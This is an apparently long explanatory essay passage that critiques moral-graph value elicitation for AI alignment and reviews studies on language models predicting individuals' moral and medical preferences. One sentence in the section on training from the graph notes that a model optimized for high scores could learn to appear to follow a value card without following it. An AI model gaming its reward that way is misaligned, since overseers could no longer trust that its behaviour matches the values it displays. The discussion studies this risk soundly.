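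H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when the four answers are equally common. If 80% say "wiser", 10% "unrelated" and 10% "unsure", the entropy is about 0.92. If 40% say "wiser", 5% "less wise", 30% "unrelated" and 25% "unsure", hardly anyone thinks the arrow should point the other way, but the entropy is about 1.77 because most people did not see a gain in wisdom. The entropy rule catches cases like this, which a count of votes for and against would miss.

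### The moral graph

The paper writes the moral graph as G_m = (S, C, U, V, E). The parenting question supplies an example of each part.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S, scenarios | Situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave | A parent asks about a child who refuses to do homework |
| C, contexts | Short phrases for the morally important aspects of a scenario | "When motivation is an issue" |
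| U, users | The people taking part | A parent who joins the trial |
| V, values | The cards that remain after merging | Igniting Curiosity |
| E, edges | Judgments that one value is wiser than another in a context | An arrow from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity |

The whole procedure is a function, MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E). The organisers choose the scenarios (S) and recruit the users (U), and the procedure produces the contexts (C), values (V) and edges (E). A language model writes the contexts, which matter because the same two values may need no edge, or one in the opposite direction, in a different context. For example, a parent might agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue, but still want discipline when the child is running towards a road.

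### Ranking the values with PageRank

To find the leading values in each context, the paper uses PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Imagine a reader who moves from card to card. With a probability called the damping factor, d, the reader follows an arrow out of the current card, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise the reader jumps to a random card anywhere in the graph. From a card with no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run:

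score(v) = r + d × Σ score(u) / L(u).

The sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and r is the share of time each card receives from random jumps.

Suppose participants judged A wiser than B, C and E, and judged D wiser than A. Then B, C and E each point to A, and A points to D. With a damping factor of 0.85, the usual choice for web pages, r is about 0.095. B, C and E have no incoming arrows, so each scores 0.095. A scores 0.095 + 0.85 × (3 × 0.095), or about 0.34. D scores 0.095 + 0.85 × 0.34, or about 0.38. D ranks first, even though it has one incoming arrow and A has three, because D's arrow comes from a highly ranked card.

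Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone for the best person they know and follow the referrals. The 2023 design illustrates the same idea with three participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. If Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this subject, perhaps Alice's vote should also count towards Carla's value, even though Alice may never have seen it.

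Indirect votes like Alice's can raise the ranking of a value that few people would express in an interview. For example, a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner might express an uncommon value about advising frightened patients, and other people might recognise it as better than their own once they read it. The doctor's value would rank near the bottom if values were ranked by how many people expressed them.

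The ranking is sensitive to small changes, however, as variations on the same example show.

| Version of the example | Score of A | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| As above, damping factor 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Damping factor 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| No arrow from A to D | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| A also points to a sixth card, F | 0.31 | 0.22 |

D beats A only if the damping factor is above two-thirds. The paper does not give the value used, and the participants' answers could not determine the right one. The institute was more open about this choice in its earlier design. It included an adjustable setting for how far to follow the arrows beyond what people had directly endorsed, and warned of a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy.

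The last row of the table is stranger, because A finishes first even though participants judged both D and F wiser. A points to both values, and PageRank divides A's contribution between them. But if learning to choose by D removes the need for A, a second improvement on A should not put A back on top. Dividing the contribution makes sense for web pages, where a link is a sign of importance and a page can share its importance among many others.

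### Does "wiser than" carry over?

Counting indirect votes assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, meaning that if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. For a single person this follows naturally from the definition, because if A makes B unnecessary and D makes A unnecessary, D should make B unnecessary too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and found some support for it over one step, but say longer chains need more research.

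The arrows in a moral graph combine the judgments of many people, and a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. Suppose three participants rank values A, B and D from wisest to least wise. The first ranks them A, D, B; the second D, B, A; and the third B, A, D. Two of the three think A is wiser than D, two think D is wiser than B, and two think B is wiser than A. The arrows form a loop, so no value ranks as the wisest. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual judgments into group decisions, call this the Condorcet paradox.

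The Meaning Alignment Institute expected loops to be rare and to reveal power struggles, in which each group votes for whatever protects its interests. In the example, though, nobody is protecting an interest. The procedure leaves loops out of the graph and makes no recommendation there, so that people can settle the dispute another way. A loop may also go unnoticed because no participant compared the two values that would have completed it. PageRank then treats the remaining arrows as a consistent progression towards wiser values.

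### Training a model on the graph

The 2024 paper only sketches how developers could train a model on the graph. At each point in a conversation, a language model would identify the moral context and retrieve the highest-ranking value for it. The model in training would write several possible replies, and people or another language model would score how well each reply followed the value's card. Developers would then use the scores as they already use raters' preferences. The attentional policies should make scoring easier, because a rater can judge more reliably whether a reply helps someone find a trusted mentor than whether it is "good".

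The context can change during a conversation. If someone asking for advice starts to panic, the model should then follow a value suited to a person in distress. Another approach would be to generate a reply for each applicable value and train a reward model to prefer replies based on values higher in the graph.

In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the next stage, Klingefjord warned that a graph might have to be larger than expected before it improved on existing methods. *Wise AI* proposed training a model on synthetic data, meaning examples that another model had written. The result was the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model from 2024. A chain of prompts identified the considerations that mattered for each training question, and another step wrote a reply to fit them. The model marks which parts of its replies each consideration inspired, so a user can see, for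 example, that a suggestion about extreme sports came from attention to feeling fully alive. *WiseLLama-8B* shows that a model can learn to use the format of a values card, but it does not test the graph, because language models rather than participants supplied the considerations.

### A snapshot instead of an inference

Klingefjord and colleagues present their method as an alternative to CEV, which they interpret as telling an AI to work out what the wisest versions of people would want and then do it. They object that the AI would treat people as black boxes, observing their behaviour and simulating their wishes. They liken this to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and tries to infer a reward function, a numerical measure of what the person wants to achieve. If nobody can read the inferred function, it may differ from people's real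 values without anyone noticing until the AI acts on it.

They would rather use "a snapshot of what humans care about" as the training target. Anyone could then read the cards, see which context led to an unwanted reply, and trace a leading value back to the people who expressed and voted for it.

The objection fits systems that learn from behaviour better than it fits the 2004 proposal, in which Yudkowsky imagined starting from a complete readout of a brain. It still matters for both, because people could not easily check inferences drawn from either source. But training a model on a readable graph does not make the model readable. Training turns the cards into scores and uses the scores to change a neural network, and a model strongly optimized for high scores could learn to sound as though it were following a card without actually following it.

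The graph also includes only changes in values that people can already recognize as improvements. Each arrow covers a short distance, in Yudkowsky's terms, because participants accept the change after reading one brief story. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the graph may be a poor guide in situations very different from any that humans have faced. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows, which people would then check.

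The Meaning Alignment Institute sets three conditions for this to work. The AI must be unable to make any arbitrary change seem wise, people must still be able to follow its reasoning, and a long series of reasonable steps must not end in a biased or bizarre graph. The order of the steps might affect the result, as with Railton's small changes of belief. Voters approving one step at a time would not detect this, because each compares only two neighbouring cards.

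## What did the moral-graph trial show?

The Meaning Alignment Institute ran its trial in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. It recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the national population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the interview and judge three stories. Together the participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows.

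Nearly everyone (97%) finished the interview with a values card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". It's harder to tell whether GPT-4 helped them reach the right card. The 97% includes the participant who asked three times for "Religious Adherence" to apply only to Christians.

### What participants thought of it

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 95% felt that the merged version of their card represented them well. The institute also reported that 71% said the process clarified their thinking and 75% gained respect for people across the political divide. Republicans were more positive than Democrats about their cards and the clarity they gained, while Democrats gained more respect for the other side.

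Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether people with strong political commitments resented the chatbot's questions. A language model rated how ideological each person's first message was. People whose first messages were ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, so there is little sign that participants thought the chatbot was trying to convert them.

People may still approve of a card partly because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds to a study in which people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students, and attributes the difference to style. GPT-4 wrote every card in the trial, usually from a few hasty messages, and many people would like a card that expressed their opinions better than they had.

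Feeling represented is also poor evidence of having reflected. The researchers did not record what participants wanted ChatGPT to reply before and after the process, so nobody can tell whether their preferences changed. The closest evidence of reflection is that 71% found their thinking clearer, but someone who had only found better words for an old opinion might give the same answer.

The paper describes another survey result, also 89%, in two different ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. The appendix's version would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that most of these people had come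 to see another value as better, while someone can accept their value's position as fair and still prefer it to the winner. But the appendix cites the main text for its number, so the main text's description is probably the accurate one.

The institute itself cautioned that participants had judged only the process, not a model trained on its results. It expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some participants disliked.

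### Agreement across party lines

Participants' judgments about which values were wiser formed only one small loop. The institute also found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat with different values both judged a third value wiser than their own. It took this as evidence that people disagree about values less than they seem to. These cases show that agreement across parties is possible, but not how common it is.

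The question also made agreement easier, because the interviewer asked what ChatGPT should take into account, not what the girl considering an abortion should do. The institute chose this more abstract question because it expected people to keep disagreeing about the exact reply. In the part of the graph that deals with religion, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues think this value is less ideological than the messages people started with. But one of those messages said abortion was murder, and the winning value leaves that conviction out entirely. Supporters and opponents of abortion could both endorse the value and still expect opposite advice from ChatGPT. The trial did not test whether people who agreed on a value would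 also agree on which reply best followed it.

The absence of loops is less impressive than it sounds, because the graph connects only 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, and a loop can't appear where nobody has voted. Many of the other pairs would make little sense to compare, though. The institute's first report gives a more informative figure: of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. The report doesn't give the number dropped for having too wide a spread of answers.

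Each arrow is also based on few votes. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. With 15 votes, an 80% vote in favour has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

### Did the stories decide the votes?

The most serious reason to doubt the arrows is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no condition in which other participants read about the same change in reverse.

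The story about discipline and curiosity could easily be reversed. In the reversed version, the narrator used to chase every new interest and finish nothing. Then a friend who practised the violin every morning persuaded the narrator to keep a routine, and months later the narrator finished a piece of work for the first time and was prouder of it than of any passing interest. Many readers might agree that this narrator had become wiser too. If so, their votes on the original story would not show that curiosity is wiser than discipline. Near-unanimous votes don't settle the matter, because everyone who voted on a change had read a story in its favour.

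Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they decide. The comparison has some merit, since two cards without a story give a reader little to think about. But in America in One Room, experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, whereas the trial's participants read a case for only one side. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the method, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations. That would remove some of GPT-4's influence, but real stories can be just as one-sided.

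Later experiments make the worry more plausible. Participants in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) considered everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. They trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both. In another experiment, a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice that seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five.

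These experiments differ from the trial, whose participants judged a fictional narrator instead of taking advice. But the experiments do show that agreement with a model's moral suggestion can be weak evidence that someone has weighed the reasons for it.

### Reversing the stories

A fairly cheap experiment could settle how much the stories mattered. For each pair of values, a model would write two equally long and vivid stories, one for each direction. Each participant would read one, chosen at random. The table shows three possible results for the parenting example, with invented numbers.

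| Said "wiser" after moving to curiosity | Said "wiser" after moving to discipline | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | Participants think curiosity is wiser, whichever story they read |
| 80% | 75% | Participants mostly agree with the story in front of them |
| 80% | 45% | Both the values and the stories affect the vote |

Any of these rows could explain the 80% in the original trial. In the second row, participants might sincerely believe that both narrators had learned something, since an aimless person may need discipline and a rigid one may need curiosity. The arrow would still be unjustified, because one value counts as "wiser" than another only if it makes the other unnecessary.

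With 100 readers for each story, the margin of error on a result of 80% would be about 8 points. Testing the ten most influential arrows would take 2,000 judgments, or about 670 people reading three stories each. A third group could compare the cards without a story, and a different model or human writers could supply some of the stories. The researchers could then rebuild the rankings from each set of votes and see whether the same values won. Asking participants again a few weeks later, when they had probably forgotten the story, would also help. The experiment matters more now than in 2023, because today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and could probably write more persuasive stories for either direction.

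### Choosing cards from other questions

A graph that covered only three questions would be of little use to a chatbot, so Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards from one question applied to others. They showed participants a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and asked which would be wise to use for their own. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and from the others 38.3%. The researchers concluded that the values carry over to new situations.

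The program's method of selecting cards could have produced much the same result. It took the 12 cards with the highest approval rates and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own card. Participants therefore saw only cards chosen for their similarity to something they already cared about. For example, someone who had talked about curiosity in parenting might see a card about encouraging questions, which came from the discussion of the rioters' weapons, and reasonably choose it.

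The equal percentages might also mean that participants did not distinguish much between the cards. Most of the cards describe admirable ways of paying attention, and a person who approved about four in ten at random would produce the same figures. This possibility conflicts with the paper's other claim that the graph gives detailed guidance about which value belongs in which context. If a card for one question seems equally suitable for a very different one, the card alone does little to help a model identify its situation. A better test would add randomly chosen cards and a few that plainly don't fit. If participants rejected those but still accepted cards from other questions, the case for generality would be much stronger.

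### Values from people with experience

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. To test this, they used a language model to find conversations about the abortion question in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. They found 60, covering 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added votes from more participants, it rose to the top under PageRank, the ranking method that counts indirect votes, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

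This result fits the hope that other people can recognise a value they did not voice themselves. But it concerns one value on one question, although the paper's abstract says such results happened often. The researchers did not report how the 19 other values voiced by people with experience fared. They also did not report how often people without experience voiced "Informed Autonomy", so it may have been popular for reasons unrelated to expertise.

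People with relevant experience also reached different conclusions. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" had once been prepared to have an abortion, and so seems to qualify for the experienced group, but that participant's value lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth". The stories GPT-4 wrote may also have been slanted towards autonomy, which would have helped the experienced group's most common value to rise. A stronger test would identify the experienced group's values before the vote, track all of them, and repeat the exercise on subjects where outsiders can verify expertise, such as medicine.

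### The comparison with Collective Constitutional AI

The main alternative to the trial's method was Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 Anthropic project. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to compare possible answers and produce training data. In the collective version, members of the public submit statements on Polis, an online platform, and vote on one another's. The statements with the broadest support across different groups of voters become the constitution.

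Klingefjord and colleagues object that this favours vague statements, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". For comparison, they ran two Polis discussions of their own, each with a sample of 300 people that matched the US population. In one, they repeated Anthropic's general request for chatbot rules and reused 25 of its opening statements. In the other, they asked about the girl considering an abortion and used 25 first messages from the moral-graph interviews as opening statements. Moral-graph participants gave higher ratings on every question the researchers compared, including whether they trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about.

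The second discussion is the fairer comparison because it used the same question, but the procedures still differed. Moral-graph participants had a personal conversation with an attentive chatbot, received a polished card and read stories, while Polis users voted on unedited messages. Any of these differences could explain the higher ratings. Having people vote on finished values cards in Polis would separate the benefit of the interview from that of the graph. Neither comparison would show which procedure finds wiser values, since both measure what people think of taking part.

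The researchers also demonstrated how each method might guide a conversation about a child who hates taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. GPT-4 followed cards from the graph in detail, while Claude 2.1 had trouble getting specific guidance from the public's principles. One of the researchers played the parent, so the exchange did not test which advice parents would prefer.

### Since the trial

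The Meaning Alignment Institute planned next to build a graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world, which it expected to cost $50,000. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether people preferred it. The institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes a large synthetic graph as funded and in progress. It also includes an unfunded proposal to use a graph in San Francisco's housing debates.

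No one appears to have built a second graph from people's answers since. The institute released WiseLLama-8B, the small model trained on synthetic conversations, but without the paper Klingefjord had promised. He had also promised that crowd workers would evaluate the model, but his final report on the grant gives no results.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a trial outside the United States or a critique of the trial. All the evidence on how well the method works comes from its designers. They say it may work differently in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates, and they had not yet compared Americans by income.

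The Meaning Alignment Institute has meanwhile broadened its work. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* (July 2025) announced a programme, involving more than 30 researchers, to align both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. For example, a social network might treat a person's wish for friendship as "engagement", its managers might treat it as the number of daily users, and investors might treat it as revenue. The researchers want a way of recording values that would keep the original wish recognisable at each level.

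Edelman and colleagues set out the theory, which they call "thick models of value", in the position paper that accompanied the announcement. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the term to philosophers' distinction between thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate but describe little, and thick ones such as "cruel", which both evaluate and describe. A thick model would distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fashions, represent norms that people share, and keep enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations. Edelman and colleagues contrast thick models with bare preferences and with unstructured text such as a list of principles.

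The moral graph is their main worked example, but they add no new data about it. They describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical" and say it is an open question whether moral-graph elicitation can scale to larger and more diverse populations. Li is also concerned that when alignment depends on people explaining their values, communities with better institutions for public discussion may get better-aligned systems, which could widen existing inequalities.

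Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to negotiate for the public when events move too fast for a vote, such as when a company's AI plans a project that would displace many people. Such a representative would have to infer what people would want in situations they had never considered, which brings the method closer to the extrapolation that its designers criticised in CEV. The trial's only numerical evidence about carrying values from one situation to another is the comparison between 38.2% and 38.3%.

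The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026) addresses a different question, whether AI systems should have a stable character of their own or simply follow rules. It favors the long description of character in Anthropic's new constitution for Claude over OpenAI's more rule-based approach.

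## Can a model predict one person's moral judgments?

A simulated person is a language model given data about a real individual and asked to answer as that individual. Simulating someone's more reflective self has to start with a simulated person, and errors in that first simulation will carry over into the reflective self's answers. Current models predict many survey answers well, partly because many people give the same answers. They are much worse at predicting where one person's answers differ from everyone else's. Researchers have run few tests on purely moral questions.

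### Building a simulated person

The easiest method is a demographic prompt, which lists facts such as someone's age, sex, religion and political party and tells the model to answer as that person. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a list fits many people. Two runs of the same prompt may therefore produce characters with conflicting opinions, and neither may resemble the actual person.

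A long interview gives the model more information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues built an AI voice interviewer for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). It asked 1,052 American adults for their life stories and their views on social issues, and based its follow-up questions on their answers. The interviews lasted about two hours and produced transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's transcript in the prompt and told a model to imitate the speaker.

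Past survey answers can serve the same purpose. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, then repeated 88 of the questions a few weeks later. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers from such a record.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on a person's own writing. One early model, fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works, produced answers convincingly similar to his. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on many people's chat messages and forum comments, then had it write replies for people it had not seen in training, based on their earlier messages. When human judges saw a real reply beside a generated one and tried to pick the real one, they chose the generated reply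 57% of the time for chats and 50% for forum comments.

Language models can imitate how a person sounds more easily than how they reason. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from the papers of 217 AI researchers. Models read a researcher's earlier papers and then attempted a problem on a topic new to that researcher. Another model scored how closely each attempt matched the researcher's real paper, from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 scored 3.13 with the researcher's own papers, 2.94 with another researcher's papers and 3.22 with no papers. A person's past writing may therefore be a poor guide to their views on a moral question they have never discussed.

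### Group averages and individuals

A model can predict a group's average answer without being able to tell its members apart. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dora rate, from 0 to 10, how wrong it is to break a promise to a dying friend, and their answers are 2, 5 and 8. The table shows three sets of predictions.

| Predictions | Ana (2) | Ben (5) | Dora (8) | Group average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
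| The average for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The right answers for the wrong people | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| The right order, but all too high | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Predicting 5 for everyone gives the right average and a fairly small error, but contains no information about Ana. Shuffling the real answers gives the right average and spread, but would be useless as a stand-in for any of the three people. The last set of predictions has the wrong average but correctly shows that Dora objects most and Ana least.

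To test whether a model distinguishes between people, researchers calculate the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, separately for each question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an early experiment that instead calculated the correlation across moral scenarios, and found that GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. This shows that the model could tell which acts people generally condemn most, but it could have scored just as high without being able to predict how one rater differed from another.

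### Predictions from interviews

The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became well known for a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative to participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the models got right. Demographic prompts scored about 70% on the same scale.

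A later revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and gives the unadjusted figures for 150 questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

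Dividing by 79.5% gives the combined method an adjusted score of about 92%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75% on that scale, so most of the 92% requires no knowledge of the individual. A more informative result is that the combined method covers two-thirds of the gap between predicting the most common answer and matching participants' own consistency. It also agreed with the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a simulation that had no personal information.

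Some of this success comes from finding answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might work nearly as well.

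### Predictions about unfamiliar questions

Digital twins did much worse when researchers tested them on new topics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants for 19 further studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures, and scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length.

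| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the full record, GPT-4.1 was slightly better at putting people in the right order, but its accuracy hardly improved. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on the best GPT-4.1 results.

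People might simply be too inconsistent for anyone to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this possibility by dividing each answer into four parts:

answer = m + a + b + e.

Here m is the average answer to the question, a is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, b is their lasting view on this particular question, and e is the part that changes when they answer again. In the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, a accounted for 6.4% of the variation around the average, b for 54.8% and e for 38.8%. The model captured about a tenth of b, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

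Ahn and colleagues also compared models with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline serves the same purpose as the no-change baseline in tests of reflection. It beat the models in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. However, it needs other people's answers to the same question, which gives it an advantage.

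Fine-tuning on survey answers made the models' predictions vary as much as real people's answers in one dataset, but it made the models worse at predicting individual opinions in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could check. Making simulated answers more varied therefore does not necessarily make them more accurate for each person.

The interview results may be better partly because they came from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any that Ahn and colleagues examined. But Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached 69.0% on the General Social Survey with the same interviews and surveys and no fine-tuning. The main reason is probably that the interviews and surveys covered many of the same subjects as the questions the models answered, whereas the 2025 studies asked about subjects that the participants' records barely covered.

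### Moral choices

Few of these studies report moral questions separately. The nearest equivalent in the interview study is a set of five games, played for real money, in which people could share with a stranger, trust a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined interview and survey method had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic prompts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Hours of personal information improved predictions of what people said about politics and religion, but not of how they played these games.

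Peng and colleagues found higher correlations on questions about conflict and helping others than on political questions and questions where people want to make a good impression. Many moral questions belong to several of these categories. Ahn and colleagues found that the model captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation on ten questions about support for public policies, compared with under 1% on 29 other questions. Someone's party and general ideology probably predict their support for a familiar policy better than their reaction to a new political situation.

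*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests purely moral judgments by asking people which patient should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices produced little or no consistent improvement in predicting the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82% correctly, or 76% when people could also be undecided, so the choices contained useful information that the language models did not use. For a narrow decision that people make repeatedly, a simple statistical model may be a better proxy than a language model, although it cannot answer other kinds of questions.

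De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, tried to capture views that people find hard to put into words. Ten people played themselves in a role-playing game about digital privacy. In one scene they had to decide whether to spend time helping a concierge set up an email account. They kept diaries of their reasons and afterwards compared the game with their own lives. GPT-4o turned each player's record into a written moral profile, then predicted the player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount.

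The model predicted 81% of the answers when instructed to interpret the records as an anthropologist would. It predicted 68% without the anthropological material, and 51% from the players' records alone, with no description of the game. Each figure is based on only 100 answers, so the margin of error on the 81% is about 8 points. The researchers compared these three versions only with one another, and not with simply predicting the cautious answer for everyone, which might also have scored well if most players had become wary after a game about online scams. Several questions, including the one about the QR code, are more about prudence than morality.

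Predictions can fail when they rely on how people describe themselves. One participant, a former law-enforcement officer, spoke as an expert during the game but left difficult decisions to the group. In the questionnaire, this participant was willing to scan the unverified QR code. The model predicted only six of the participant's ten answers correctly, because the record showed how confident the participant sounded but had little evidence of competence.

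### The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

The most developed practical proposal for simulating a person comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Under the standard of substituted judgment, whoever decides for her should choose what she would have chosen.

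Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to guess their answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates were right 68% of the time, and neither earlier discussion nor being chosen by the patient made a significant difference.

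A high score may reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, because almost every patient wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and surrogates identified only one of them. Kappa for this question was only 0.18, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

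An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would survey many people about treatment and predict what a patient would want from the answers of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Critics objected that what other young women want is the wrong kind of reason for a decision about S, even if the prediction is accurate.

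The personalized version, known as P4, would instead fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, health records, answers to questionnaires about treatment, and choices made in games that require trade-offs between values. Relatives' accounts could fill gaps. Developers could give medical information more weight by repeating it more often during training. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how certain and strong those preferences were.

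Nobody had completed and tested this design by April 2026, when its proposers replied to their critics. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the closest working system, which is not based on a language model. The system used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It reached 70.6% accuracy and outperformed the participants' partners, but this is still close to the 68% that the earlier review reported for surrogates.

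### Objections to the predictor

Several critics doubt that language models are accurate or consistent enough for decisions about life and death. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that models should be compared with relatives, who are also fallible, and that only experiments can settle the matter. To support their optimism, they cite the 85% score from the interview study, which they describe as accuracy close to people's own consistency. The unadjusted results give weaker support, since predictions based on interviews were only about ten percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The study also did not ask about treatment for patients who had lost the ability to decide.

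A model might also fall back on opinions common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. Peng and colleagues' results suggest the problem is serious, because their twins' answers were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to the real people's answers. The later interview results show that richer, more relevant data can reverse this, at least for ordinary survey questions.

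Checking the predictions is also difficult. A patient who has lost capacity cannot confirm them, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on healthy people, using imaginary cases, and on people shortly before they lose capacity. They acknowledge that neither test removes the uncertainty, which also affects every human surrogate.

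Some critics argue that respecting patients means understanding their reasons as well as predicting their choices. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is useful even if nobody knows why he would or wouldn't. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would not want to live if he could not communicate. Relatives could judge whether the email was relevant, but they could not be sure that the model had based its prediction on it.

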